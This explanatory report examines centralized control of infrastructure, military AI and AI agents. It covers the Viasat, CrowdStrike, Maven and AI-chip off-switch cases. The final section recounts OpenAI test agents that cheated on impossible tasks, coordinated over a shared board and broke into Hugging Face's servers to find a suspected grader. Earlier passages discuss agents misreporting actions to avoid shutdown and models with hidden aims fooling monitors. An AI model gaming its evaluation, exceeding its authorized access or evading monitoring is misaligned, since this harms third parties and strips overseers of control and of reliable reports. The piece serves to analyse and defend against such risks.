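The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to take over when it fails. They suggest training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Of the document's recommendations, this one best addresses what happened at Natanz, provided the other sensors do not report through the same controllers. Workers may also detect a false display by hearing a machine strain, but only if they are on site.

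The agencies say that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed limits to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This is in some tension with the rest of their advice. Anomaly detection could catch faults that a fixed limit would miss, but the detector may depend on the same data as the AI it monitors, and what it treats as normal can drift. It would be safer to add anomaly detection while keeping the fixed limits in equipment the AI cannot change.

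In May 2026 six agencies from five of those countries published advice on AI agents, which can plan and act without continuous human direction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense, but says organizations should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says a person should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

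The directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down. An agent's reports could therefore be as misleading as the readings at Natanz. They recommend that several independent monitors compare the agent's reports with the system's logs, and that the agent be unable to write to those logs.

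They also suggest having redundant agents check each other's work. Moderately risky actions would require several agents to agree, and the riskiest would also require a person's approval. Three agents built on one model, like three processors running one program, may all agree on the wrong action if the model has a hidden aim or a single deceptive document can fool it. Using different models would help, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. The person giving final approval also needs information that does not pass through the agents, such as the reading on a tank's pressure gauge.

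## Remote management of many devices from one place

A company that runs a satellite service has to configure and repair modems remotely, because there is no technician on site at, for example, a farmhouse with a modem on its roof. Thousands of devices with different owners, spread over a continent, can therefore depend on a single management center. An industrial plant, by contrast, can keep some staff on site and cut its outside connections in an emergency.

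### Viasat's modems

The American company Viasat sells satellite broadband in Europe through its KA-SAT satellite. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder got into the part of the ground network that staff used to manage customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the intruder sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at the same time. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, including most of those that had been active in Ukraine, and many did so within about 45 minutes.

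The intruder took control of the management system but used it only for disruption. The modems carried out commands of a kind they were designed to accept, and Viasat found no sign of tampering with the satellite, the modems' software or the normal update process.

Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours and fully within several days, but restoring customers' modems took longer. Some modems recovered after over-the-air updates, but others could no longer connect to receive them. A factory reset would have restored those modems, but Viasat found it more efficient to send replacements, and had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March. Attacks on the network continued for many weeks, according to the summary of a Viasat talk in DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*.

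The German manufacturer Enercon used the same satellite service and lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, with a total capacity of about 11 gigawatts, roughly nine times that of the sites attacked in Poland in 2025. As in Poland, the turbines kept generating. They were far from Ukraine and the intruder may never have thought about them, but they were affected because they relied on the same supplier as the people under attack.

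The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and says it caused a loss of military communications at the start of the war. The size of that loss is disputed. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first called it huge but later said the army had used the modems mainly as a backup.

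Divisions within the network kept the damage from spreading further. The attack hit one consumer section, which a Eutelsat subsidiary still ran for Viasat after a sale in 2021. Viasat directly managed its government customers and its customers on the move, and they kept their service even though they used the same satellite. The unfinished handover, as well as good security design, may have helped contain the attack.

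### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can watch for malicious programs. The company often sends the software small files that describe new threats. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* says CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers and designed these files to respond to new threats "at operational speed."

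CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, as part of regular operations. SecurityWeek explains that the file called for 21 pieces of data but the software supplied only 20, and that CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught the mismatch. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

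CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. Many of those crashed again at each restart, before they could receive a correction, so someone had to repair them one at a time. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers in contact with the company was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

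The company had sent the file to everyone at once. In a staged release, it would have sent the file to a few computers, checked that they still worked, and then sent it to more. The table assumes that 8.5 million computers are the whole fleet, that the file crashes each one on arrival, and that the company again takes 78 minutes to stop the release.

| Release plan | Computers that crash | Delay before a good file reaches everyone |
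|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million | None |
| 1% at first, 10% after one hour, everyone after two | 850,000 | 2 hours |
| 1% at first, 10% after two hours, everyone after four | 85,000 | 4 hours |

The first stage has to last longer than the company takes to notice a problem. The company might take longer to notice when fewer computers crash, so it should halt the release automatically when computers that have just received a file stop reporting. But the delay means the last computers wait four hours for protection against a new threat.

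CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages, test them more thoroughly and let customers control when they receive them. It also added a check so that the software doesn't try to read data that isn't there. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, and started testing a way for their software to run outside the kernel. If the software ran there, a similar fault would be more likely to stop the security program than the whole computer.

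Microsoft also developed a way to send repairs to computers that cannot start normally, which would have saved technicians many visits in July 2024. It is another channel for changing many computers from one place, and it works even when almost nothing else on them does.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* says nobody could have used the bug to take control of a computer, and that the company protects its update files from tampering. That protection helps against outsiders, but it could not have stopped the July file, which came from CrowdStrike itself.

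### A remote switch in every home

*Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), by the Cambridge researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, had described a more dangerous version of this problem years earlier. Energy companies were planning to install electricity meters that they could switch off remotely. The researchers warned that this would create a "strategic vulnerability" that hackers might use to cut off customers' supplies (The Register, 2010).

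*Smart meter security*, a later survey by Anderson and Fuloria, explains that the companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who didn't pay. They could then move a household to prepayment without getting a court order or sending a crew. But the same switch gives an enemy a way to black out a country without bombing its power stations or transformers. Britain planned to have one licensed company control all 52 million of its electricity and gas meters. The company's control center would therefore need protection from hostile governments, and utilities had no experience with such attackers.

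Recovery could be slow. Anderson and Fuloria expected a government to let any competent person bypass dead meters, and thought contractors might then need a year or more to visit every house. They estimated that replacing 100 million European meters would cost about $20 billion and take five years. In Soweto, South Africa, a single design fault had already forced utilities to replace 55,000 meters by hand.

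In 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power to about 225,000 customers within six hours by going to the substations. If someone had switched off those customers' meters, and the power companies had been unable to switch them back on remotely, the crews would have had to visit every home. A hundred crews each resetting 40 meters a day would have needed about eight weeks.

The survey recommends designing security into the system from the start and keeping control of household appliances local. Each home would have a gateway, a small computer that reads electricity prices and runs appliances when power is cheap. The German security agency wanted this gateway to be a hardened, trusted device. Anderson and Fuloria thought that would make it too expensive and too closed, and proposed a manual override instead. If malicious software made millions of gateways turn appliances off, people could switch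 off the gateways and wait for a repair. They argued that attackers would also have less reason to target a gateway people can do without.

The override is harder to apply to the meter, because a household that could reverse a disconnection could keep its supply without paying. A country could leave the switch out of its meters and still get accurate remote readings, but its energy companies would have to go back to sending crews to disconnect customers. Britain kept the switch but requires both the energy supplier and the central company to authenticate each disconnection command. The central company also holds back commands when a supplier sends more than an agreed number. An intruder at one supplier might still disconnect some homes, but would find it much harder to disconnect a city.

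No attacker is publicly known to have switched off a country's meters, so the danger and the estimates of recovery time have not been tested in practice.

### Why owners keep the channel

Removing remote management would prevent this kind of capture, but it would also leave devices with the flaws they had when installed, such as the default passwords at the Polish wind and solar farms. An intruder who learns of a flaw can keep using it until someone has visited every device to fix it. Most equipment is almost certain to have such flaws, while capture of the whole management system is rare.

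A central channel can also stop a fault from spreading. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, which spared computers that came online later that morning. Without such a channel, owners would be like Iran's government in March 2026, which apparently could not call off some of its own units.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that run on many computers. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent and discovers that they behave dangerously in certain circumstances. If it can update or stop them all from one place, it may need only minutes, whereas some copies may run for weeks if each customer has to act separately. But anyone who captures the update channel can install their own model on all of those computers. If the company uses an AI to manage the channel and that AI is misaligned, it could do the same without having to break in.

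*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says shutdown can be difficult because AI systems are distributed, and because another system may have to take over a critical task such as driving. It also calls for verifying that neither human error nor increasingly capable AI can lead to harmful use of emergency mechanisms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the security of an AI off switch as an open research question. It considers threats from hackers, people who want to seize power illegitimately, and a misaligned AI that uses the switch to shut off other AI activities, which could include the systems that monitor it.

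### Limits on updates and stop orders

An owner can keep the remote management channel but limit how much anyone can do with it at once. Separate accounts and keys for each group of devices would confine an intruder to one group, as the divisions in Viasat's network did. A cap on the number of commands per hour, like Britain's cap on disconnections, gives staff time to notice a problem.

Staged release works well against faults that appear quickly but does little against an update that behaves normally until every device has it. An AI model with a hidden aim could pass through all the stages without revealing it. Requiring a second organization to examine and approve each update offers some protection, provided its examiners don't rely on the same tests or AI model as the developer.

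Local refusal gives the owners of the devices the final decision. A hospital can delay an update for a day and see how it affects others. If everyone waits, however, nobody finds the faults, and a hospital that always waits is exposed to new attacks for longer. The setting that allows refusal must also be one that the remote channel can't change. A physical switch meets that requirement if staff leave it in the right position, which they did not do with the key switch at the Saudi plant.

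These limits slow down an emergency shutdown as well as an attack. Owners can partly avoid this by requiring several approvers and a staged release for orders that change what a device does, while letting one person order an immediate stop. This is sensible for a fleet of AI agents that write software, where a stop loses a few hours of work, but it would be reckless for electricity meters, where an attacker could use the stop command to cut off customers' power.

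Devices should also be able to recover without the remote management channel. A computer that fails to start several times in a row could automatically return to the last version that worked, which would have reduced repair visits after the CrowdStrike crash. The owner would have to store that version where remote commands cannot erase it.

### Off switches for AI chips

Some researchers want to build remote shutdown into the chips that train and run advanced AI. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission. The design does not depend on an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip's work. A block starts with an allowance of zero, adds to it when it receives a valid license,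 and subtracts from it with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the work it controls.

Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of a large AI chip, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. But all the blocks could take authorization from the same source, so although enforcement would be distributed within each chip, authority over every chip in the world might depend on one set of keys.

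Someone could steal the keys and keep dangerous systems running, or destroy them and disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licenses that last for days so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work. But longer licenses weaken the switch. If licenses last a week and chips renew them at evenly spread times, the average chip runs for another three and a half days after the authorizer stops granting renewals.

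Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a license. This protects against theft, but each extra approval required makes it easier to stop the chips by withholding permission. The table shows the effect if five governments hold keys.

| Approvals a license needs | Governments a captor needs to keep chips running | Governments a captor needs to stop all chips |
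|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring approval from three of the five parties is the only rule that protects equally against wrongful approval and blocked approval, because either would take three parties. If all five must approve, any one of them can shut down the world's AI chips by refusing or by losing its connection for long enough.

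Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has built a prototype of such shared control, and that designers have not settled what should happen when one party doesn't respond. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept "a single point of geopolitical leverage." Ansari also cites an estimate that controls on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

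In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chipmaker NVIDIA objects on security grounds, arguing that kill switches "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. It points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air traffic radar systems. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without such controls, but Anderson and Fuloria made much the same objection to switches in meters. Varying the chip designs would partly answer it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that an adversary who defeated one design could then attack only a fraction of all chips.

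NVIDIA accepts optional software features that the user controls, like remote wipe on a phone. These would avoid giving an outsider power over the chips, but they would not help if an AI had taken over the user's computers, because the AI could turn them off.

The U.S. Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch smuggling by verifying where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the methods could be inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, and that the act may become part of the annual defense bill. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports that the act, as first proposed, also called for a study of ways to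 stop unauthorized use.

Someone who seized control of a chip management system could do much less harm if the chips only reported their location than if they needed permission to run. False locations could hide smuggling or cast suspicion on honest owners, but they would not shut down a data center. That would change if governments adopted what Ansari calls region locking, in which a chip stops working when it cannot prove where it is.

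## AI in the US military's command systems

The US military has moved much of its intelligence, planning and targeting onto one software platform, the Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026. Maven does not command forces, and people still approve strikes. The military has not yet connected all its sensors and weapons to one network, but it has made much more progress in giving its headquarters the same operational picture, the same tools and often the same AI models.

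### What Maven joins together

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, because analysts were working 16-hour days watching the footage. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version.

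The software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a video or satellite image. A user can select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and see how the program ranks them. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

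Stanley told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven gave everyone from a forward-deployed operator to the president a "single-pane-of-glass" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). From 1 October, the Marine Corps made accounts available at every level of the commands it covers (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

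US allies are also adopting Maven. NATO's version became fully operational in June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven in November.

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Targeting also takes far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

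If 20 people working 12-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets in a day, they would have a little over 14 minutes of staff time for each target, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours. Central Command surely had more than 20 people on targeting in the Iran war and had prepared many targets beforehand, so its staff may have had more time for each. But replacing analysts with software leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

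### Who decides on a strike

Analysts are supposed to check what the software detects, and a person orders the strike. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in June, saying that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He said AI helps choose when to hit a target that a person has already selected, given the weather and the position of friendly forces.

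This seems to conflict with Stanley's demonstrations, in which an object the software detects becomes a target. The two accounts could both be accurate if specialists choose fixed targets, such as buildings, before a war and Maven finds mobile ones, such as missile launchers, during it. Even then, the software partly shapes the decision of an officer who picks from a ranked list.

An intruder or misaligned AI that took over Maven would therefore gain influence over many headquarters at once, but not direct control of their weapons. It could hide an enemy unit, misidentify a friendly one or rank a bad option first. Pilots and missile crews might still object, but many of them would be relying on information from the same system.

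It is unclear how well the military has protected Maven against this. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with stable funding, by the end of September. A former senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) suspected that the rush had left "a lot of flaws" in its security. The official gave no examples, and Feinberg wrote in his memo that the change would bring rigorous testing.

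### The unfinished network of sensors and weapons

The Pentagon also wants to link the sensors, data, weapons and decision-makers of all the services, so that a ship could fire at a target an Air Force drone had found without officers passing the details by telephone. The effort is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and Maven is becoming its main interface.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders have considered having a single office run the effort. They requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management network in the 2027 budget. But anonymous sources told DefenseScoop in August that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond fragmented deployments. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had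 no framework to guide the effort and that the services were duplicating one another's work.

This fragmentation wastes money and slows joint operations, but it also limits how many weapons can be controlled from one place. No public account describes a node that can direct the weapons of every service, and most of the ships, tanks and aircraft that Steckler counted still have crews. If the Pentagon completes the network, it could keep some of this protection by letting a headquarters see all the weapons without letting it command all of them.

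### GenAI.mil and the drones that follow a pilot

GenAI.mil gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using it every day. Later figures suggest that many of them use it only lightly. Graham (2026) reported in September that *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, but Harper (2026) reported the same month that *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, about a quarter as many.

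Most of the uses Michael described, such as writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, are far from combat. By June, staff had created more than 100,000 AI agents for particular tasks. Some of these agents give guidance on the law of armed conflict, according to Stanley, so a wrong answer could affect what an officer thinks is legal.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that take their tasks from a crewed aircraft, are much closer to the use of force. The Air Force has flown prototypes from two manufacturers since 2025 and has said that a person will authorize any use of weapons. If a drone loses its link to the crewed aircraft, its behavior depends on instructions it already has, as with the small drones in Ukraine.

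| System | Advises, decides or acts | People between it and the use of force |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Advises, and passes on users' orders | Analysts, the officer who orders the strike, and usually a weapon's crew |
| Joint sensor and weapon network | Carries data and orders, but is unfinished | Commanders and crews in each service |
| GenAI.mil | Advises, and does some office tasks | Everyone who uses its output, then the normal chain of command |
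| Drones led by a crewed aircraft | Act, within tasks a person assigns | The person in the crewed aircraft, and that person's superiors |

The drones have the fewest people between the software and a weapon, but each crewed aircraft directs only a few drones. Maven affects far more of the force, with more people in between. A program to develop semi-autonomous swarms, which Stanley calls Swarm Forge, could eventually affect much of the force with few people between the software and the weapons.

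### What Anthropic could refuse

Language models let Maven's users ask questions in plain English, find patterns among thousands of detections and develop courses of action. Until 2026 all those models came from Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks.

When the Pentagon and Anthropic renegotiated their contract in 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon had earlier accepted restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop them. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work. President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

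Anthropic sued, and DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that a federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless."

Anthropic could refuse new terms, but none of these accounts describes it withdrawing a model that forces were already using. US forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran war at about the time the Pentagon was ordering its removal. A company may be unable to switch off a model on a classified network, though it can decline to supply the next version. The government could not make Anthropic accept new terms, but it could make other companies choose between Claude and their Pentagon work, at least until the court ruled against the government.

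Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because adding one to a classified system takes a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one model, but Palantir's software still connects whichever model the Pentagon uses to Maven's data and users. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. If that gives a contractor control over updates, an intruder there could be as dangerous as one at a headquarters. The CrowdStrike failure showed that a faulty update from one vendor can disable many systems at once.

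A supplier's right to refuse can also protect against an insider, such as a leader who wants machines to replace soldiers who might disobey illegal orders. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would hinder that leader. But nobody elected the company, and commanders need to know that their software will be available in a war. Congress could better address both objections by setting limits that apply to every supplier. Otherwise, the government can turn to a company that asks for fewer restrictions.

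### When every headquarters makes the same mistake

If officers at different headquarters consult the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer, and a commander may take their agreement as confirmation.

Suppose, for illustration, that four headquarters each ask an AI whether a false report is plausible, and each AI has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming it. The chance that all four confirm the report is one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but close to one in ten if they all use the same model and data. Checking with the same model at three more headquarters therefore adds very little protection against error.

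The Pentagon's move to several AI suppliers should help users catch a model's mistakes. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion." But three models can still make the same mistake, for instance if someone gives them all the same false document. The Pentagon is also building what Stanley calls a "single source of truth" for warfighting data. With a single source, officers don't have to argue over which of several databases is right, but they have nothing to check it against when it is wrong.

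Bad data can cause this problem even when the AI makes no error. In the Iran campaign, Central Command reportedly created targeting coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show a school. According to Air Force Times, people were still waiting for an official explanation of whether anyone had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Shanahan, the retired general, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to check its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. Consulting more models would not have corrected the old intelligence unless one of them had newer information about the site.

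### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, personnel across the US military received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

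ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what was on board. With more help from AI, the analyst rewrote this result in the military's usual format for intelligence reports, which commanders normally trust, and sent it out.

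The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, so the military called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war."

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. It is also unclear why the officials looked again. If a rule required a final review before a boarding, the military can expect that rule to work next time, but it can't rely on somebody happening to have a doubt.

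In both cases, people outside the software caught the error by rechecking the evidence. They had time to do this because a ship takes hours or days to reach port and a boarding party needs preparation. A headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets in a day cannot give each one that much attention.

Nobody had captured anything, and the analyst had no authority to order a boarding. The report alone set forces moving because its recipients trusted its format. An intruder or misaligned AI could exploit the same trust without forging an order. Shanahan was concerned that nuclear advisers might unknowingly rely on an assessment a language model helped write, and the same concern applied to this conventional operation. A label identifying what AI had contributed, with a link to the original manifest, would have given readers a reason to check the report sooner.

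The incident supports more central control of how AI output is verified. CNN found that military and intelligence organizations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The Pentagon could require the same checks everywhere while letting its organizations use different models. Requiring a single model could spread the same error to every organization, even if each kept its own checks.

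### Whether AI ends mission command

Mission command works partly because generals who cannot see the battlefield have to trust the officers who can. A shared live map lets generals see more of it. Simonetti and Tripodi predicted in 2020 that leaders who could watch a squad would be tempted to direct it, and Maven now offers the president and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the same platform that operators at the front use. Even if leaders don't use it to give detailed orders, subordinates who know that their superiors are watching may start asking for permission.

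Others expect AI to let units do without large headquarters, which are easy to find and bomb. Much of a headquarters staff gathers and sorts information, which a small computer near the front can increasingly do. The Pentagon plans what Stanley calls "data centers in a box," some small enough to fit in a backpack. They would analyze drone video and intercepted signals even without an outside connection. Iranian strikes on commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war gave the Pentagon another reason to spread out its computers.

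The Pentagon is building for both centralized and distributed control. The computers it has sent forward for the Iran war also send data from the front back into Maven, which gives senior leaders more information. A commander could hide the 20-person targeting cell in a few vehicles near the front and let it work alone, or a distant superior could use Maven to do much of the cell's job.

The Army is teaching Maven through its Mission Command Center of Excellence, which is responsible for the mission command doctrine that some people think Maven will end. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (US Army) reports that instructors are preparing standardized eight-hour operator training. It is harder to train officers to disagree with the system than to operate it, but exercises could do so by cutting the connection to headquarters without warning, or by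 putting a false unit on the map and checking who notices.

Even if the small computers let units operate without their headquarters, the units may still share a flaw. The Pentagon plans to train its largest models at a few national centers, adapt models at regional ones and run AI on the small machines at the front. If units run copies of a centrally trained model, a hidden fault in it could reach all of them, including those that can fight alone. Such units would have distributed authority and message paths but centralized software. The prediction of micromanagement looks more likely in a small war in which communications work. The other view is more plausible against an enemy that can jam signals and destroy headquarters, because commanders would have little choice but to let units act on their own.

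### What is public about China's approach

China discloses much less about its military AI than the United States does, so outsiders depend heavily on doctrine, military newspapers and procurement notices. Chinese strategists expect what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions and coordinates forces. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which the Chinese military would use networks, data and AI to find an opponent's weak points and strike them with several services together. The Pentagon wants something close to this from its own joint network.

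China's political system gives its leaders stronger reasons to centralize. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party, and its commanders share authority with political commissars. Xi Jinping, who heads the Party's military commission, has removed many senior generals in recent years. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't assess a situation or make a decision on their own. AI could give such officers a ready-made plan, or help their superiors make the decisions for them. Both would shift judgment from officers to software, which leaders who doubt their generals may see as an advantage.

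Technology may also push China's military toward centralization. Michael thinks China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips as good as America's. A military short of advanced chips might keep its strongest models in a few large data centers and give units at the front weaker ones. But the Party also has reason to fear a system through which one disloyal official or intruder could influence the whole army. Outsiders do not know how many Chinese units already use such tools, or what those units may do if they lose contact with headquarters.

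## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The US military's AI mostly advises people, who then decide what to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, so the case tests whether dividing AI among many nodes makes the nodes independent.

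Two reports from 26 August give most of the facts about the attack. OpenAI wrote one about its own systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They studied the agents' recorded reasoning and messages.

### How separate agents became a group

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and gave each a practice target to break into through a specific flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them posted a request for help where other agents could see it.

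Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with reduced safeguards.

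The group soon developed its own centers. The agent that started the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget, which began assigning work to others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the newer agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack itself. Although OpenAI had not designed a network, the group resembled what Baran called a decentralized network, with several hubs.

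The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped Hugging Face's servers would hold clues about this scorer. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, according to an AI classification that the investigators had no time to check closely.

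OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Hundreds of them attacked another company because they shared the mistaken belief that the check existed. They based this belief on the same research paper about the test, and each new agent got the conclusion from the board.

### What the agents reached and how it ended

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which makes this a capture rather than a disruption. They downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked computers). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service.

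OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using an earlier message board but let the test continue. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the old board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents still tended to look for a channel to communicate through, and they had a new board the next day.

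At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but think something outside the group of agents probably shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not at first know its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, which set off another alert. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and used material that the earlier group had left behind. OpenAI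 connected the two cases on 20 July.

Recovery was then fairly quick. OpenAI stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI ran every copy on equipment it controlled, which gave it a strong means of recalling the model once it knew of the problem. But agents had already taken over part of that equipment, and if they had taken more, they might have been able to interfere with the shutdown.

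### Many copies, little independence

The agents had separate tasks and workspaces, but they could leave messages on a service they shared. A Polish heat plant had a similar weakness in 2025, when a private mobile network connected it to a wind farm it had no reason to contact. In both cases, the owners thought they had kept the systems separate.

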